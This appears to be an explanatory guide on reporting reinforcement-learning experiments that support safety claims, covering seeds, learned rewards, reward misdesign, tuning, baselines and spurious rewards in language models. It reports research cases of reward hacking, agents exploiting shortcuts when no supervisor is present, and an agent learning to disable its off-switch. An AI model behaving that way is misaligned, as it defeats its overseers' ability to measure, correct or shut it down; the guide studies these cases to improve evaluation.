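# How to report reinforcement-learning experiments that support safety claims

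## What a safety claim about a trained agent rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. Researchers use it to train simulated robots, programs that play video games and, more recently, language models. Some of their papers make a safety claim, which is a statement that a policy, a training method or a reward avoids a named harm under named conditions. A reader can check such a claim only against what the paper reports, so it helps to know the parts of the experiment and which of them the claim is about.

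### Agent, environment, reward and policy

The agent is a learning system made up of its algorithm, the neural network or table that stores what it has learned, its inputs, its memory and its method of exploring. Reinforcement learning with a neural network is called "deep" reinforcement learning. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, usually a simulator. In a gridworld, for example, it is a board of cells that the agent crosses one move at a time. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one pass from a starting position to an ending.

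Training pushes the agent towards a high expected value of the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away weighs about 37% of what it would weigh now. The policy is the rule for choosing actions that the agent has learned at a given point in training. Training keeps changing the policy, while a test normally freezes it.

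Papers define these terms differently. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent as a distribution over policies, often a single policy. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses "agent" for one individual and "algorithm" for the process that produces many of them. The broad sense, which covers the whole learning system, is the useful one for safety because two systems can share an algorithm's name and differ in everything else.

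The problem specification consists of the reward, discount factor, time step, termination conditions, observations and actions. The reward matters most. *RL-STPA* (2026), a paper on hazard analysis, notes that the reward function implicitly defines every objective, including safety. If hitting a shelf does not lower a robot's reward, directly or through lost time, training will not discourage it. Many safety experiments therefore keep a second signal, the cost, which counts or weighs safety violations separately from the reward. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), who train simulated drivers in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, state the resulting problem in its usual form, which is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a fixed limit.

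The reward used in training may also differ from what the designers want. The true reward measures what they want, and a policy's regret is the gap between its true reward and that of the best possible policy. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward but poorly on the true reward.

All of this also applies to language models. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the episode ends with the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code, and the result is the reward.

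### Training runs and seeds

Training involves a lot of chance. The network usually starts from random weights, the agent tries random actions, and the simulator may add its own randomness. A seed is the number that starts these random choices, and a training run is one complete training of one agent from one seed. Two runs of the same method from different seeds end in different policies, sometimes very different ones. Patterson and colleagues compare runs to laboratory rats of one subspecies. Each rat has its own genes and history, so watching one rat in a maze is not enough to describe the subspecies.

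Even runs with the same seed can differ. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces an earlier experiment on reward hacking, documents leftover randomness in two common software libraries that can cause this. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of drivers with the same effective configuration. On the four seeds the sets had in common, the share of catastrophic episodes (those with more than four times the budgeted cost) differed by 11.5 percentage points between the sets.

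"Seed" can refer to a test episode as well as a training run, so a paper that reports "50 seeds" could mean 50 training runs, or one training run tested on 50 episodes. On their hardest driving task, for example, Tetteh and Fleming trained policies from ten seeds, then tested each on 50 episodes with separate seeds, numbered 10000 to 10049. That makes 500 test episodes but only ten training runs.

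### Learning a reward from comparisons

For some tasks nobody can write down a good reward, but people can recognise good behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips by fitting a reward function to 900 human comparisons between pairs of short video clips. The comparisons took less than an hour of human time. A reward function fitted to human or synthetic data is called a learned reward.

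The reward and the policy learn together. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, divide the loop into four phases:

1. The current policy, random at first, acts in the environment, and the system stores clips of its behaviour without any reward attached.
2. A labeller, human or synthetic, looks at pairs of clips and picks the better one in each.
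3. A fitting procedure adjusts the learned reward to match all the choices made so far.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy against the current learned reward, and the loop starts again.

The agent in this loop is the sampler agent, since its behaviour supplies the data.

Phase 3 needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Let R(A) be the learned reward summed over the steps of clip A. The standard rule, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that the labeller prefers A to B at

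exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the predicted probability that the labeller picks A is about 73%. Fitting adjusts the reward to maximise the probability of the labeller's actual choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, so when the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes no prediction, and the comparisons cannot determine the constant.

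Researchers check the fit by holding back some comparisons and testing how well the reward predicts them. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the data for each of their reward networks. Those comparisons came from the same sampler as the rest, and the labeller sees only situations that the sampler reaches, so the check doesn't cover other situations. If the sampler stops visiting one corner of a grid early in training, few comparisons cover that corner, and the labels barely constrain the network's reward there.

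With human labellers, nobody can say exactly how well the learned reward matches the true one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the usual assumption that the labels come from a ground-truth reward that no one can observe. The game score can be the wrong substitute for that reward. When Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had people label clips of the game Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalised the character's death, which the score does not. Many experiments therefore replace the person with a program that computes its answers from a specified true reward. The true reward is known exactly only in such synthetic experiments.

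### Three kinds of safety claim

The sentence "our system is safe" can be about a policy, a training method, or a reward. Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Why that evidence stops short |
|---|---|---|
| This policy is safe | Many test episodes of the one frozen policy, under the named conditions | Another run of the same method can end in a different policy |
| This training method produces safe policies | Many training runs, each tested over many episodes | The runs may all avoid the situations in which the reward is wrong |
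| This reward or specification is safe to train on | Several downstream agents, scored by the true reward or by cost | An agent unlike the ones tried may still find a flaw |

The unit of analysis for a claim about a single trained policy is the episode. More episodes give a better estimate of how often the policy causes harm in situations like those of the test. That rate may be the only number that matters to someone who plans to deploy exactly this policy, but it provides very little evidence about what the same method would produce from another seed.

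A claim about a method has to average over runs. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates results for the method from results for individual policies. It uses ten seeds per method, runs 1,000 test episodes on each resulting policy, and reports the worst seed's safety rate alongside the pooled figures. A pooled rate of 99% could come from ten policies that are each safe in 99% of episodes, or from nine that never fail and one that fails in 10% of episodes. The worst seed's rate distinguishes these cases, which matters to a user who trains once and could get the policy that fails more often.

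In Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiments, the catastrophe rates of the two sets of runs with the same effective configuration differed by 6.8 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the task. Their method's reported improvement on the hardest task is 12.2 points, so the noise is similar in size to the effect. Bad runs can also be rare enough to miss. Patterson and colleagues describe a simple navigation task on which about 5% of runs of DQN, a well-known algorithm, end very badly. A set of ten runs will include none of these about 60% of the time.

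Consistency in training also does not imply consistency in the finished policy, or the reverse. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on seven simulated control tasks. The two with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, were relatively inconsistent across repeated runs of their finished policies. SAC had this problem even though it beat TD3 on every measure of reliability during training. These experiments measured reward, not harm, but the same distinction applies to risk. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) separates the risk shown by spread across training runs from the risk shown by a fixed policy's worst-case results.

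A claim about a reward is broader still, because it covers agents that do not exist yet. The direct test is to freeze the reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and score that agent by the true reward or by cost. This new agent is a downstream agent, which McKinney et al. call a relearner. Because it starts untrained, it encounters situations that the sampler had long since stopped visiting or never entered. McKinney et al. and Ibarz et al. both found learned rewards that worked for the sampler but failed for a new agent.

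People want a learned reward they can reuse, for instance with a stronger algorithm or a different network. McKinney and colleagues grant that someone who only needs passable behaviour in exactly the training environment can keep the sampler's policy and throw the reward away. But they argue that in that case the method has learned a policy with the help of a reward, and calling it reward learning is inaccurate.

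A hand-written reward, or a checking program in RLVR, is fixed before training begins, so every run produces a downstream agent in the sense above. A claim about such a reward needs evidence from agents trained in different ways. Twenty runs of one training method are good evidence about that method but weaker evidence about the reward, since all twenty may explore in the same way and miss the same loophole.

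Both good and bad downstream results can be misread. Ibarz and colleagues point out that an agent can do badly because the learned reward is wrong or because the agent failed to maximise it, so a single failure does not identify the cause. An agent can also look safe because it has learned nothing. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports no reward hacking in its runs with a learned approval signal, but those runs had at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and the paper warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A positive control addresses this problem by including a comparison agent that does behave unsafely, which shows that the experiment could have detected the behaviour.

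### An invented example: the warehouse paper

The following paper is hypothetical, but each part of it is common. It presents a reward for a warehouse robot that moves on a 10 by 10 grid. The reward is learned from 2,000 comparisons and agrees with 94% of held-out comparisons. Five training runs of the sampler agent each produce a policy, which is tested for 200 episodes. The robot has no collisions in any of these 1,000 episodes. The paper describes the agent only as "a standard deep RL agent" and concludes that "the learned reward is safe".

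A reader who has nothing but this paper cannot tell:

- which algorithm and network the authors used, whether the agent remembers earlier steps, and whether it was still exploring during the tests;
- whether the robot observes the whole grid or only the cells around it, whether anything else on the grid moves, what counts as a collision, and whether a collision ends the episode;
- whether people or a program made the comparisons, how long the clips were, and from which stages of training they came;
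- how many comparisons the authors held out, and whether the 2,000 include them;
- whether the five runs shared one learned reward or each fitted its own, in which case "the learned reward" is five rewards and the 94% may describe any of them;
- how long each run lasted, how many settings the authors tried beforehand, and whether these five were all the runs they made;
- whether the test episodes began from positions that the robot had already met in training;
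- whether the robot delivered anything in its collision-free episodes, or mostly stood still;
- whether an agent trained on a deliberately bad reward would have collided in the same tests;
- whether anyone has trained a new agent on the finished reward;
- which harms, besides collisions, the word "safe" is supposed to cover.

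## Specify the agent and the problem it was given

The invented warehouse paper calls its robot "a standard deep RL agent". There is no standard agent, and the choices this phrase leaves out can decide whether a policy is safe. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on the same small grid tasks, with a hidden performance score representing the true reward. On several tasks both agents failed in the same way. In a boat race, for example, both collected reward by moving back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. On other tasks only one agent failed, because of how it learned.

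### What to describe, and why it matters

A planner computes its actions from a model of the environment, while a learner finds them by trial and error. Value iteration, for example, is a planning method that computes the best achievable future reward from every state. If a warehouse reward has a loophole that takes 40 exact moves to reach, value iteration will find it, but a learner that explores by random moves probably never will. The learner would then miss the loophole only because its search is weak, and a more capable agent could still exploit it. A paper that uses a planner should also give its planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, because a robot that plans five steps ahead doesn't account for a collision on the sixth.

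Different learning algorithms can learn different behaviour in the same task. Rainbow, a value-based method, estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. A2C, a policy-gradient method, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, so it can settle on a policy that stays random. This difference mattered in a task where the agent picks one of two boxes and an adversary, guessing from past choices, hides the reward in the box that the agent seems least likely to pick. A2C learned to randomise and did almost as well as possible. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory move took it left or right, which worked reasonably well until the exploration rate fell close to 1%.

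An on-policy method learns the value of the policy it follows, including its exploratory moves. An off-policy method can learn about one policy while it follows another. Q-learning, the best-known example, estimates the value of each action assuming that every later action will be the best one. In another of Leike and colleagues' tasks, the agent can drink whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky is worth 5 points and the gold 50, but drinking raises the agent's exploration rate to 90%, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated values as if it would then go directly to the gold. When the experimenters replaced its update rule with Sarsa, which is on-policy, the agent avoided the whisky.

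Even the name "Rainbow" does not fully specify the agent. The published algorithm adds up rewards over several steps before each update, but Leike and colleagues turned this off. They note that with three-step sums the agent quickly learns to leave the whisky alone.

On-policy learning was riskier than off-policy learning in the off-switch task from "AI Safety Gridworlds". One tile in a corridor shuts the agent down half the time, and a button on a longer route disables the shutdown. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is off-policy, did not, as theory had predicted. But Rainbow's result required a small change to the code, so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had chosen.

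Architecture and size can matter too, though not in a consistent direction. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. In one, the agent must cross an island to a goal without entering the water. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to head for the water, while the 14-billion-parameter model, in one training run, reached the goal with a near-maximal score. In the boat race, models of every size ended up moving back and forth on a single tile.

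A policy can respond only to what the agent observes. In Leike and colleagues' absent-supervisor task, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes. Both agents could see whether the supervisor was there, and they took the shortcut when it was not. An agent without that information would face an average penalty of 15 points on the shortcut. Each step loses the agent one point, so the safe route would score higher on average if it was less than 15 steps longer. Such an agent could look well behaved only because it couldn't tell when the shortcut carried no penalty.

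The encoding of the observations also matters, because a different encoding might produce a different safety score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large language model, had the best true score of the four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested on the off-switch task without further training. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the letter I, which marks the interruption tile, for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had picked up the item.

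A robot that sees only the cells around it and has no memory cannot account for a worker who has just stepped behind a shelf. More memory does not always help, though. In the absent-supervisor task, Çağatan and Zhao lengthened a model's record of its own moves from 2 steps to 10, hoping it would detect its own exploitative pattern, but the model still converged on the unsafe shortcut.

A report needs to describe how the agent explored during both training and testing. A2C and Rainbow both solved the island task, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, which matters for any claim that covers the training period. In testing, an agent that still acts randomly 1% of the time makes an average of two random moves in a 200-step episode, and one such move next to a ledge may be enough to make it fall. The equivalent for a language model is its sampling temperature, which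 controls how often it departs from its most probable next word.

### Rewards that suit only one agent

Designers often adjust a reward until their own agent behaves well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. A reward made this way may work only with the agent its designer used.

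Booth and colleagues define this problem by analogy with overfitting in ordinary machine learning. A learning context consists of an algorithm, its hyperparameters (settings that the designers choose, such as the learning rate) and the problem without its reward. Write M(r, D) for the average true performance of policies trained on reward r in a set of contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a narrow set D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

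M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

where D is the wider set of contexts. In words, r₁ wins in the contexts where its designers tried it and loses across the broader range.

The test problem is a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and some walls block the way. The agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry at any step unless it ate on the step before. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

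A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues drew the numbers from a fixed set between −1 and 1 and dropped the reward functions that plainly favour standing at the water and drinking, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each, ranked the reward functions by true performance, then changed one setting and ranked them again. For the comparison between algorithms, which took far more computing, they used 107 reward functions that experts had written.

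| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (every pairing of PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

The measure is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means that the rankings agree on about 53.5% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%. Knowing which rewards worked well at a discount factor of 0.99 therefore barely helps predict which would work well at 0.8.

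Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each score averages only ten runs. Booth and colleagues therefore reran the most extreme cases. One reward gives −1 in every state except "neither hungry nor thirsty", which earns 0.1. Over 1,000 further trials, agents trained on this reward were fed for about 6 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 47 when it was 0.8. Another reward at first led to about 46 fed steps per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In 30 new runs the gap shrank to roughly 28 against 3, which is still large. The scores cover all of training, so they measure how fast an agent learns as well as how well it performs by the end.

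The same paper describes a study of 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters for Hungry Thirsty. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit, meaning they had tried and abandoned a reward that clearly beat their final choice when the experimenters trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO or A2C on both. The threshold for a clear lead was 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, which is fairly low, and the 68% depends on it.

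The other result does not depend on any learning algorithm, because Booth and colleagues used value iteration to find the best policy for each submitted reward. For 16 of the 30 participants (53%), that policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that each state should be scored by how good it is. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants reasoned this way, and few considered how rewards add up over an episode.

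Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards: one that defines the true problem, and a training reward that designers can adjust to help the algorithm learn. For a safety paper, this means reporting both rewards and identifying the agent the designers used while adjusting the training reward.

### The problem specification

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined the rewards in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They chose ten of the papers for a full reconstruction of the reward and the task, which typically required detailed correspondence with the authors. A paper should give enough detail for readers to check its safety claims without contacting anyone. They judged that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, meaning extra reward for behaviour that the designers expect to help, such as staying near the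 centre of the lane. Shaping can change which policy is best, and the change can go unnoticed because the agent may also learn faster.

They offer eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first five shows a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last three is a warning. On each of the first three checks, most of the rewards they examined failed, and often all of them did. The examples below apply the checks to the warehouse robot.

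| Check | What a failure could look like in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The robot earns points for driving down the middle of the aisle, whether or not it delivers anything |
| 2. Mismatch with people's preferences | Everyone prefers a late delivery to a broken shelf, but the broken shelf scores higher |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | A delivery earns 10 and a collision that prevents it costs 100, so a trip pays off at any collision risk below 1 in 11 |
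| 4. Learnable loophole | The robot picks up a delivered box and delivers it again |
| 5. Missing attribute | Nothing in the reward measures damage to goods |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two separate terms penalise the same collision |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designers raised the collision penalty until their own robot stopped crashing |
| 8. Incomplete problem specification | The paper leaves out the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the termination conditions |

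Each item that a report omits from the eighth check can reverse which behaviour is best. Suppose each time step lasts one second and the robot can deliver a box in two ways. A shortcut earns 10 points after 2 steps but scrapes a shelf, and an inspection after 20 steps takes away 6 points. The long way round earns 10 points after 8 steps and does no damage. With discount factor γ, the shortcut is worth 10γ² − 6γ²⁰ and the long way 10γ⁸.

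| Discount factor | Shortcut | Long way | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.89 | 9.23 | Long way |
| 0.90 | 7.37 | 4.30 | Shortcut |

Whether a perfect learner damages the shelf depends on the discount factor, and the switch happens at about 0.95. The warehouse and the points are the same in both cases.

Changing the length of the time step can have the same effect. If the simulator runs at ten steps per second and the discount factor stays at 0.99 per step, the discount over a full second is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the shortcut again has the higher discounted return. If a paper reports "γ = 0.99" without the time step, readers can't tell how much the agent discounts rewards over a given length of time.

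Termination conditions matter just as much. If the episode ends at delivery, the inspection never comes, and the shortcut is better at every discount factor below 1. Çağatan and Zhao saw a real case on the island, where each step loses one point and entering the water ends the episode. A model that drowns after 5 steps loses 5 points, compared with 50 for one that wanders for 50 steps without finding the goal. Training therefore favoured drowning early over wandering, and the smaller models learned to walk into the water.

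When a reward is learned from comparisons of equally long clips, those comparisons don't determine the constant added to the reward at each step. This constant matters a great deal if episodes can end early, because a large positive value encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while a large negative value encourages it to end the episode by any means available, including a crash. The paper should state how the constant was set.

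### Base models and prompts

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned a great deal from a huge body of text. A prompt template also wraps every question in fixed wording. The base model and the template both belong in the description of the agent, because either can produce a result that seems to come from the reward.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With correct rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points from 49.4%. Accuracy still rose by 21.4 points when rewards were assigned by coin flip, and by 24.1 points when the rewarded answers were those that matched a chosen wrong answer. For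 models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, these spurious rewards mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Someone who had tested coin-flip rewards only on Qwen could have mistaken them for a training method that works on other models too.

In the version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a bias in the GRPO algorithm, which limits, or "clips", how far a round of updates can move the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). With a typical limit of 20%, a token that starts at probability 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but the algorithm discards any push that would take it further outside the band. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. The algorithm therefore discards some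 downward pushes but no upward ones, which makes the model more likely to write what it was already likely to write.

Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. After training on spurious rewards, over 90% of its answers contained code.

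Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept the clipping mechanism but think it amplifies memorised answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate was zero. On freshly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

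The memorisation test is hard to dismiss, and it makes MATH-500 a poor basis for claims about this model. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. Long sums differ from competition problems in more ways than being new to the model, and the correct reward in that experiment gave partial credit for close answers, unlike the usual right-or-wrong score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation and traces memorisation to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data are clean, since none of its datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. The cause remains in dispute, but both sides advise testing on more than one family of models.

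Prompts alone can produce changes of similar size. Shao and colleagues forced each answer to open with a sentence proposing to use Python. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that an irrelevant prompt beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4% on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template lowers the base model's score, so much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score the model gets without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticise the baselines in several papers of this kind, argue that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

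These experiments measured skill at mathematics, and there is less evidence on safety, but it is similar. In the text version of the boat race, Çağatan and Zhao found that Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a true score of −9 when the prompt did not mention a goal and 22 when the prompt asked for laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from the same family, scored 48 when the prompt did not mention a goal. GPT-5-mini scored 13 at its default reasoning effort and 21 at high effort.

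A paper on a language model should name the exact model and version, print the whole template, and give the sampling temperature, the length limit and any reasoning-effort setting. If it claims that a reward made the model safer, it should also report the model's safety before training under the same template, and preferably the effect of a random reward and the result on a second family of models. Çağatan and Zhao tested their models before training. All of them scored near the minimum, without the gap between received reward and true score that appeared later. This is good evidence that training produced the gap.

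### A full description

The warehouse paper could replace "a standard deep RL agent" with a paragraph like this one, in which every detail is invented:

> The agent learns without a model of the warehouse. It uses double DQN, a value-based, off-policy method, with one-step returns. Its network is feed-forward, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and outputs one value for each of five actions (four moves and waiting). Each observation consists of the 5 by 5 block of cells around the robot, with each cell coded as floor, shelf, worker or delivery point, plus the direction of the delivery point. The network receives the current and previous observations and has no other memory. The agent takes random actions in training, with a probability that falls linearly from 1 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps, and takes none in tests. One step is one second, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step.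 The reward comes from the learned reward network, which takes the current observation and action as input. We subtract this network's average output over the comparison clips to fix the additive constant. We separately record a cost of 1 for each attempt to enter a cell that holds a shelf or a worker, but the agent never receives this signal. One worker moves at random, one cell per step. The robot starts in a random empty cell. An episode ends at delivery or after 200 steps, and a collision does not end it. The value update assumes no future reward after delivery, but still includes estimated future reward when an episode ends at the time limit.

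## Record how the agent was trained and tuned

Two teams could follow that paragraph exactly and still produce different policies. It describes the robot's network and the warehouse, but it omits the learning rate, the length of training, the number of settings tried, and the reason for testing this particular policy. The training record supplies this information, and several of its entries can reverse a safety comparison.

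| Entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Environment steps and network updates | An undertrained agent may avoid harm only because it does very little |
| Hyperparameters, every value tried, and the rule for choosing among them | The safest of 50 settings is partly the luckiest |
| Tuning effort for each baseline | A tuned method can beat an untuned one for that reason alone |
| Normalisation of observations, rewards and costs | It changes what the network receives and how much a violation weighs |
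| Code and library versions | Programs that implement the same algorithm differ in detail |
| Compute and hardware | Readers can judge whether the methods had equal resources and whether anyone could repeat the work |
| Rule for choosing a checkpoint | The tested policy may not be the one that training ended with |
| Discarded runs | The missing runs may be the unsafe ones |

A paper should report updates and computing time alongside environment steps, because agents given the same number of steps can receive different amounts of training. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) gave an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm 500 million steps each in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe-learning methods. The off-policy algorithm reused every stored step about 16 times on average, and on one task it took 41 minutes to train, compared with 13 for the on-policy algorithm.

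Normalisation can change the task. If an agent trains on reward minus cost and the code multiplies the reward by 0.1 before subtracting, each violation counts ten times as much relative to the reward. Many agents also rescale their observations using running averages that change during training. The test code has to load the final averages and keep them fixed, because otherwise the same network receives different inputs and may act differently.

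Two implementations of the same algorithm can also learn at different speeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian, a method that raises the penalty on violations whenever cost exceeds a limit. Both reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost near the limit. Their own version reached this level in about 1.0 million steps and overshot the cost limit less, while the other, running in an older simulator, needed about 1.9 million. The two setups differed in network size, in how they bounded the robot's actions, and in how their simulators computed contact with the ground. A comparison that stopped at one million steps would have shown a difference in performance even though the algorithm was the same.

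### One setting can reorder the methods

In the CRAX task Point Push, a small rolling robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. A policy counts as safe if its cost stays below 25 per episode. Three of the methods compared (PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O) use PPO's clip setting, which, like GRPO's, limits the size of each round of updates. The default of 0.3 came from software tuned for walking tasks with no safety limit. Tomilin and colleagues tried lowering it to 0.1.

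| Method | Reward at 0.3 | Cost at 0.3 | Reward at 0.1 | Cost at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 25.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 25.3 | 82.1 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS (does not use the setting) | 50.3 | 24.2 | – | – |

FOCOPS falls from first place to last, although the method itself is unchanged. Each figure averages only three training runs, but the difference is far too large to be explained by the small number of runs. Cost barely changes, because these methods keep adjusting their penalty until cost settles near the limit. The change therefore affects how much reward a method earns at a given level of safety, which is what papers on constrained learning usually compare.

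The main CRAX comparison kept the default of 0.3 throughout, so its ranking on Point Push applies to that default and does not establish that FOCOPS is the worst method on the task. In a separate, longer sweep, lowering one of FOCOPS's own settings from 1.5 to 0.5 raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2. The sweeps changed one setting at a time, so they do not show the best combination for any method.

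Some settings do change safety directly. PPOSauté, another method in the comparison, includes the remaining safety budget in the agent's observation and discounts that budget over time. On a task where the robot drives between goals, a budget discount of 0.95 gave a cost of 99.8, four times the limit. A discount of 0.999 reduced the cost to 0.2, but the reward fell to −0.6, so the robot was safe but failed at its task. Reporting only one of these discounts could make the method look either very unsafe or perfectly safe.

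### Give the baselines the same chance

A baseline is the method that a paper claims to improve on. Authors have more incentive to tune their own method than the baseline, so they should record how many settings they tried for each, over what ranges, and how much computing time they used. If their method got 60 tuning trials and the baseline ran on default settings, readers can discount the result accordingly.

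Tetteh and Fleming's results from a simulated race track are an unusually clear example of how a baseline's training setup can change a comparison. Their method adds feedback from a model that scores images against text, and 8.0% of its test episodes were catastrophic. They had two versions of the baseline, PPO-Lagrangian. The version with matching settings had a catastrophe rate of 2.5%. The other version updated its network fewer times on each batch of data, started with a slightly different penalty, and used different seeds, and its rate was 18.3%. The new method looks worse than the first version but much better than the second.

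Tetteh and Fleming treat the whole comparison as uninformative about safety because the matched baseline had only two training runs and none of the policies finished even the first stage of the track. That seems right, but a paper that contained only the 18.3% baseline would have looked like good evidence, and readers could not have detected the problem from its results.

For language models, the number of attempts at each question is another budget to match. Papers often report pass@k, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the trained model gets eight attempts and the starting model gets one, most of the apparent improvement may come from the extra attempts. More attempts also make a model look more harmful, since a model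 that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 attempts.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested published models trained with RLVR. They used one checking program, one family of prompts and matched sampling settings, and averaged the results of 32 separate attempts at each question. Of the fourteen scores they list, eight fell and six rose. The table gives half of them.

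| Model | Maths test | Published score (%) | Standardised score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0 | 39.3 |
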